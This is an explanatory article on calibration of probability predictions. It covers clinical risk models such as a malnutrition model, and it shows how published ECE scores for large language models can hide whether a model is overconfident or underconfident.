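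*Against reflexive recalibration* (2025) criticizes researchers who correct a model without asking why it was wrong. In one example, a cardiometabolic disease model's predictions were too high in an Australian study because the study defined cardiovascular disease differently. A lower disease rate could have produced the same shape. Two dementia models made predictions that were too extreme, which the article attributes to changed relationships between predictors and outcome rather than overfitting. A shape can therefore suggest what to investigate, but finding the cause requires comparing patients, definitions and coefficients. The cause matters because recalibration may stop working if, for example, a hospital later changes how it records chest pain.

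### What a pooled result can hide

The Mount Sinai hospitals in New York use a model called MUST-Plus to identify patients who may be malnourished and refer them to a dietitian. Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, compared its predictions with dietitians' assessments of nearly 50,000 patients, about 24% of whom were malnourished. The last column below is calculated from the intercept, which appears to have been fitted jointly with the slope and so applies to a prediction of 50%.

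| Patients | Intercept | Slope | Average error | Largest error | Malnourished when the prediction is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −1.17 | 1.37 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Black | −1.07 | 1.43 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 26% |
| White | −1.17 | 1.29 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Men | −0.88 | 1.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 29% |
| Women | −1.49 | 1.42 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 18% |

The pooled result matched every group in direction, because the predictions were too high for all of them, and in general shape, because every slope was above 1. But it hid the larger average error for women, which was 0.24 compared with 0.15 for men. The differences between Black and White patients were smaller but statistically significant, although the model discriminated about equally well in both groups.

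A correction based on the pooled result would have changed a prediction of 50% to 24% for everybody, which is about five points too low for men and about five points too high for women. Because there were equal numbers of men and women, these errors could have cancelled out and left the pooled curve close to the diagonal. Liou and colleagues' results suggest that they fitted a separate correction for each group. In patients from the following year, the average error was 0.02 for men and 0.01 for women.

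The correction improved calibration but made the model miss more malnourished patients. It identified 35% of them, down from 75%, and only 27% of malnourished women. The share of well-nourished patients it correctly left out rose from 74% to 93%. The correction lowered the predicted risks, so fewer patients were above the threshold. Liou and colleagues expect that a lower threshold would identify more malnourished patients. A hospital that corrects a model's predicted risks also has to reconsider any threshold it chose for the uncorrected ones.

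Errors in opposite directions can cancel when groups are pooled, even before any correction. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* (Almilaji, Webb and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that predicts cancer in patients with iron deficiency anaemia. In Oxford, the mean predicted risk was 8.5%, and 7.7% of patients had cancer. In Sheffield, the mean predicted risk was 5.5%, and 7.6% had cancer. For the two cities together, the figures were 7.6% and 7.7%, which looks almost perfect. Sheffield had only 36 cancers, and the interval for its intercept, 0.01 to 0.70, barely excludes zero, while the interval for Oxford includes zero. The opposite errors are therefore plausible but not well established, and the good pooled result does not rule them out.

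### The case against the Hosmer-Lemeshow test

Many clinical researchers check calibration with the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. It sorts patients by predicted risk, usually into ten groups, and compares the observed and expected numbers of events in each. Like the chi-squared test described earlier, it combines the differences in a way that loses their direction. In 2019, Van Calster and colleagues recommended against the test because the groups are artificial, its statistical power is low and the p-value does not show the type or extent of miscalibration.

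The p-value also depends heavily on the number of patients. The test needs about 310 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting ten-point errors like those of A to D, spread over ten groups. With 120 patients, it would miss them about two times in three. With about 31,000, it would have an 80% chance of detecting errors of a single percentage point, which would rarely affect a decision.

*Development and internal validation of a radiomics-clinical combined model for predicting axillary pathological complete response* (2026) reports a model that predicts whether chemotherapy has cleared breast cancer from the lymph nodes under the arm. In the validation patients, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test found no significant miscalibration (p = 0.111), but the calibration slope was 0.811, which suggests that the predictions were too extreme. Neither result is strong evidence, because there were only about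 12 patients in each tenth of predicted risk. Van Calster and colleagues consider confidence intervals far more important than a test. An interval for the slope would show how extreme or moderate the predictions could still be, given so few patients.

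## Language models: what published calibration scores leave out

Clinical validations often report an intercept, a slope and a curve, but tests of language models usually report only an ECE for the confidence in the chosen answer. This practice began with the 2017 work on image classifiers. Many of these papers also report mean confidence and accuracy, so readers can calculate the gap between them. Unless otherwise noted, a positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence.

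### Eleven models on six question sets

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports this gap alongside the ECE. The study tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. Each model gave a numerical confidence, either for its answer or for every option. The ECE uses ten equal-width bins and an eleventh for confidences of exactly 100%. The table shows averages across the eleven models, calculated from the study's per-model results and rounded after subtraction.

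| Question set | Task | Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 86 | 58.6% | 84.0% | +0.255 |
| HaluEval | Judging a given answer | 1,790 | 52.1% | 68.9% | +0.168 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 82.0% | 92.4% | +0.105 |
| LifeEval | Guessing age at death | 751 | 53.4% | 60.6% | +0.072 |
| SciQ | Science, four options | 995 | 96.2% | 91.0% | −0.052 |
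| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 173 | 94.4% | 82.0% | −0.124 |

In HaluEval, unlike the other sets, the model receives a finished answer, which is false about half the time, and gives the probability that the answer is correct. The "accuracy" is the share of correct answers in the set, so it is the same for every model. The HaluEval diagram is an event-probability diagram, and the positive gap means that the probabilities were too high on average.

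The study's main result is a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, a gap of +0.09. Weighting the six sets equally would reduce the gap to +0.07. Testing only on SciQ and SAT-EN would have shown the models to be underconfident.

The selection of answers may also affect the gaps. The study kept only questions that all eleven models answered in a usable format, which removed 144 of the 230 logic puzzles. It also dropped 54 answers that expressed doubt, such as "maybe".

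### The same ECE with opposite gaps

Several pairs of models have nearly the same ECE, but their gaps between mean confidence and accuracy have opposite signs. If we treat the stated confidences as fixed, the standard error of a model's gap is at most √(a(1 − a)/N), where a is its accuracy and N is the number of questions.

| Model and question set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Gap | Standard error |
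|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, BoolQ | 82.9% | 92.9% | 0.10 | +0.100 | 0.008 |
| DeepSeek-V3, SciQ | 97.1% | 86.6% | 0.11 | −0.105 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SciQ | 91.1% | 94.5% | 0.05 | +0.035 | 0.009 |
| GPT-4o, SciQ | 96.9% | 92.0% | 0.05 | −0.049 | 0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, SciQ | 95.4% | 94.7% | 0.04 | −0.007 | 0.007 |

DeepSeek-V3 is overconfident on true-or-false trivia and underconfident on science questions, by about ten points each time. The two gaps are 13 and 20 standard errors from zero, so chance cannot explain the difference.

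On the same science questions, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o have the same ECE to two decimals, but their gaps differ by 0.084. That difference is about eight standard errors, even if we treat the two models' outcomes as independent.

Llama-3.1-70B has a similar ECE, 0.04, but almost no gap between mean confidence and accuracy. On 995 questions, a calibrated model with the same mean confidence would have an average ECE of at most about 0.019, so 0.04 is unlikely to be noise alone. Overconfident bins contribute about 0.017 of the ECE and underconfident bins about 0.023. The curve probably crosses the diagonal, but this isn't certain because some of the overconfident contribution may be chance.

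LifeEval provides a cleaner comparison between a one-sided error and a crossing curve. In one example, a model learns that an American man has lived to at least 25, guesses his age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within five years of the truth. Official life tables give the actual probability for a guess k and a radius of r years:

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i.$$

Here S_i is the chance that he lives to age i, and q_i is the chance that he then dies at that age. The study uses p in place of a right-or-wrong outcome, so random variation in outcomes can't inflate the ECE.

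On this test, DeepSeek-R1 has an ECE of 0.031 and a gap of +0.028, while o3, an OpenAI model, has an ECE of 0.029 and a gap of −0.001. About 95% of DeepSeek-R1's calibration error is overconfidence, while o3's is split almost evenly between overconfidence and underconfidence. Lowering all confidences by three points would therefore remove most of DeepSeek-R1's error but would not help o3. Both errors are small, perhaps because the models recalled values from the tables. An automated check found strong evidence of specific table values in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses and 50.1% of o3's.

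The size of the gap can't exceed the ECE for the same answers, so readers can check published tables for mistakes. All 66 combinations of model and question set in this study pass, allowing for rounding. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026), which compares short and long reasoning, the gap is larger than the ECE in all five rows, so either at least one of the two columns is wrong or they cover different answers. One possible cause is a program that leaves confidences of exactly 100% out of the bins. The paper does not explain the contradiction, and its ECEs are unusable until someone explains it.

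### Benchmarks without a printed gap

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 newer models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The models stated a probability from 0 to 100 for their answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Standard had nearly the same ECE, 0.069 and 0.067. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question, so its overall gap must be negative. But the paper shows gaps only in a chart of selected models and has no table of them, so it doesn't provide a clean numerical pair.

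The sample was large enough to make the gaps worth reporting. For Claude Opus 4.6, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome was 0.103, so the standard error of the gap was at most √(0.103/200) = 0.023. A one-sided gap of −0.069 would be three standard errors from zero.

The same sample is too small to rank the best models by ECE. With 200 questions in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model with this Brier score could average an ECE of up to about 0.057. The volunteer who took the test for comparison had an ECE of 0.053, which is compatible with perfect calibration. The published spread over three runs does not include this uncertainty, because every run used the same questions.

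Refusals can also lower the ECE. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal as a random choice among four options with 25% confidence, which is calibrated by design. They have a good reason for this rule, since excluding refusals would have favoured models that refuse hard questions. But 18.7% of GPT-5 Nano's responses were refusals, so its ECE of 0.083 partly reflects how the benchmark scores them.

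Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) collected far more data for *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, with 347,496 answers from six open-weight models to questions in mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.279. The best of the separate programs they trained to predict whether an answer was correct had an ECE of 0.148. With more than 44,000 test answers per model, chance would add little to an overall ECE. But the main table omits mean confidence and the signed gap, so it can't show whether two methods with similar ECEs make opposite errors.

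### Recovering the gap from other numbers

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models to state their confidence before reasoning about a question and again after answering it. They report mean confidence separately for correct and incorrect answers. Overall mean confidence is the average of these two means, weighted by the shares of correct and incorrect answers. The gap is overall mean confidence minus accuracy. The results for the smaller, seven-billion-parameter model are below.

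| Question set | Accuracy | Gap before reasoning | Gap after answering | ECE after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 78.0% | −0.030 | −0.009 | 0.028 |
| TriviaQA | 63.0% | −0.036 | +0.082 | 0.082 |
| GPQA | 38.2% | +0.135 | +0.048 | 0.093 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | +0.325 | +0.295 | 0.296 |

On TriviaQA, the model was underconfident before reasoning and overconfident afterwards. Both gaps between confidence and accuracy were calculated on the same answers, so the change of 0.118 comes entirely from the model's stated confidence.

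TriviaQA and GPQA are not a clear example of similar ECEs with different shapes. All of the error on TriviaQA is overconfidence. On GPQA the gap is only about half of the ECE, which suggests that some bins were underconfident. But the underconfident part is only about 0.023, and GPQA has only 198 questions, each answered 12 times, with repeated answers that are not independent. Noise could account for an underconfident part that small, so the GPQA result does not establish that its curve crosses the diagonal.

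Noise also limits the comparison between training methods. On BigMathDigits, four methods gave the larger, 30-billion-parameter model ECEs between 0.022 and 0.029. Noise alone could give a calibrated model an average ECE as high as 0.016 to 0.027, depending on how often the three answers to each question agreed. Finlay and colleagues also used the same questions to choose which stage of each training run to report, which favours versions whose ECE was low by chance.

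### Hard and easy questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* attributes its opposite gaps to the hard-easy effect, a pattern from research on human judgement in which people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The logic puzzles are a good test of this explanation because they were hard for some models and easy for others. Seven models solved between 29% and 45% of them and had gaps from +0.26 to +0.55. The other four solved at least 95% and had gaps from −0.15 to +0.04. All eleven models saw the same questions, so the type of task can't explain the difference.

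Part of the effect is arithmetic, because a model's accuracy limits how overconfident or underconfident it can be on average. A model that answers 97% of questions correctly can be overconfident by at most three points, since confidence stops at 100%. Claude Haiku 3 solved 29% of the logic puzzles. Each puzzle had five options, so the option it rated most likely always had a probability of at least 20%, and the model could have been underconfident by at most nine points.

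LifeEval varies the difficulty while keeping the task the same. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Confidence rose as the allowed range widened, but by less than the actual probability did.

It would be natural to conclude that these confidences are too moderate, with a curve steeper than the diagonal. That doesn't follow, because the hard-easy effect groups answers by difficulty and a reliability diagram groups them by confidence. Let r be the correlation between stated confidence c and the actual probability a, and let σ_c and σ_a be their standard deviations. The slopes of the two regression lines are

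$$\text{confidence on probability: } r\,\frac{\sigma_c}{\sigma_a}, \qquad \text{probability on confidence: } r\,\frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_c}.$$

Regressing confidence on accuracy gives a slope that shows how strongly confidence responds to difficulty. Regressing accuracy on confidence gives roughly the slope of the reliability diagram. The product of the two slopes is r², where r is the correlation between confidence and accuracy. If r is 0.5 and the standard deviations are equal, both slopes are 0.5. Confidence then responds too weakly to difficulty, yet the confidences look too extreme because the reliability diagram is too flat.

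The study's averages give rough estimates of both slopes. For the models without a separate reasoning stage, r was 0.48, and the gap grew by 0.73 for each unit of difficulty. The first slope is therefore about 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, and the second is about 0.48²/0.27 = 0.85, which is flatter than the diagonal. For the reasoning models, r was 0.94, and the slopes are about 0.83 and 1.06. The second slopes are only approximate because they are calculated from averages over different models.

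Models are not always overconfident on hard questions. A quarter of the questions in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' benchmark concern facts that a model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The models usually stated 25% confidence, the right figure for a blind guess, but were correct more often than that, so they were underconfident on questions that should have been among the hardest. The most likely reason is that a question with no accessible answer is easier to recognise than a logic puzzle with a plausible wrong answer.

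### Stated, token-based and sampled confidence

The direction of the error also depends on where the confidence comes from. A model can state a number, as in the tests above, or a researcher can use the probability the model gives to the next token, such as the letter of an option. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* compares the two for GPT-4o and two Llama models. Stated confidence often had a slightly better ECE, but token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence. The paper warns against relying on token probabilities after written reasoning. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is almost certain to come next, even if the reasoning was wrong.

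A third way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), the models answered each question 50 times. A separate step grouped answers with the same meaning, and the largest group's share of the 50 answers was used as the model's confidence. The study covers over 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style.

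Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to how the models are trained. If a model had 70% confidence in answers that were right 60% of the time, slightly lowering the probability of those answers would improve its predictions. Training should find such a simple improvement if the model can tell in advance how likely it is to give each answer, which is hard when the answer depends on a long calculation.

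Models further trained to follow instructions were often overconfident. When they wrote out their reasoning, they were underconfident on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but overconfident on a set of mostly competition-level problems. The underconfidence comes partly from scoring only the most common answer across many attempts and using its share of the attempts as the confidence. If 30 of 50 attempts at every question are correct, confidence is 60% but accuracy is 100%, because the most common answer is always right. The point on the reliability diagram is then 40 percentage points above the diagonal. A single attempt would be right 60% of the time, so the same confidence would be perfectly calibrated for someone who asks only once.

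### Round numbers and nearly empty bins

Most confidences that language models state are round numbers. On SciQ, at least 97% of the values from GPT-4o and the two Llama models were multiples of 5%, while fewer than 1% of token probabilities were. Round values often fall exactly on the edge between two bins, so the calibration score can depend on which bin includes that edge.

Suppose a model gives 85%, 90% and 95% equally often and is right 80%, 95% and 95% of the time. Its true ECE is 0.033. If the 90% answers go into the upper bin with the 95% answers, the binned ECE is also 0.033. If they go into the lower bin with the 85% answers, the two errors cancel and the binned ECE is zero. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* describes both conventions, one in its formula and the other in its diagram caption. Giving each common value its own bin would avoid the problem.

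Some models also rarely use large parts of the confidence scale. Nearly all confidences from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst-calibrated model in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, were close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. The curve in the middle of its reliability diagram is therefore based on very few answers.

Finlay and colleagues leave bins with fewer than 10 responses out of their diagrams. This is sensible but doesn't make the remaining points reliable. With 10 independent responses and a true accuracy of 80%, the observed accuracy has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. The actual responses aren't independent, because the models answered most questions three times and GPQA questions 12 times. Answers to a single GPQA question can be enough for a bin to be shown. The omitted bins hardly affect the ECE, because a bin with nine of 3,000 responses can contribute at most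 0.003.

### Low scores from a nearly constant confidence

Finlay and colleagues also leave the training method CoCA-lite out of some diagrams because its confidences fill only one or two bins. On BigMathDigits, the larger model trained with CoCA-lite had an ECE of 0.023, almost the same as their own method's 0.022. But its confidence hardly distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUC of 0.508, compared with 0.797 for theirs.

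The CoCA-lite model's confidence values can be inferred from its published scores. If it gave every answer the same confidence c, its ECE would be |c − a|, where a is its accuracy, and its Brier score would be a(1 − a) + (c − a)². Setting c = 0.805 fits the scores on all four question sets.

| Question set | Accuracy | Reported ECE | ECE if c = 0.805 | Reported Brier score | Brier score if c = 0.805 |
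|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 0.828 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| TriviaQA | 0.621 | 0.183 | 0.184 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| GPQA | 0.614 | 0.190 | 0.191 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| SimpleQA | 0.049 | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

The model therefore appears to have output a confidence of about 80% regardless of the question. It was slightly underconfident on BigMathDigits and overconfident on the other three sets. Its ECE was low on BigMathDigits because accuracy there happened to be close to 80%, and was higher when the questions were harder.

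Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, show that the intervention with the lowest ECE can produce less useful confidences. They reduced overconfidence in small models by changing the activity of a few internal components. For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, replacing this activity with a fixed average lowered the ECE from 0.570 to 0.018 and the Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. A gentler change gave a higher ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong interventions also suppress useful information about confidence.

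### Pooling over tasks and models

DeepSeek-V3's opposite errors on BoolQ and SciQ would largely cancel in a test with equal numbers of questions from each, leaving an overall gap of about −0.003. The pooled ECE would depend on how much the confidences for the two sets overlap.

Pooling models can have the same effect. On the logic puzzles, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a mean confidence of 81% and was right 42% of the time, while o3 had a mean confidence of 82% and was right 97% of the time. The first was severely overconfident and the second clearly underconfident, but together they would have a mean confidence of 81% and an accuracy of 69%, which would suggest moderate overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* combines both in its average curve for reasoning models, but it also provides a separate diagram for every model and question set.

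The main diagrams in Khanmohammadi and colleagues' benchmark show each question set separately but combine all six models. Some sets were much harder to calibrate than others. On MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, nearly every method produced a flat curve, meaning that accuracy barely rose with confidence. The average ECEs quoted with these diagrams are lower than those in the main table, at 0.202 instead of 0.279 for stated confidence and 0.091 instead of 0.148 for the best trained method. Combining the models could lower the ECE by letting their errors cancel, but the paper describes both sets of figures as averages over models, so the cause is unclear.
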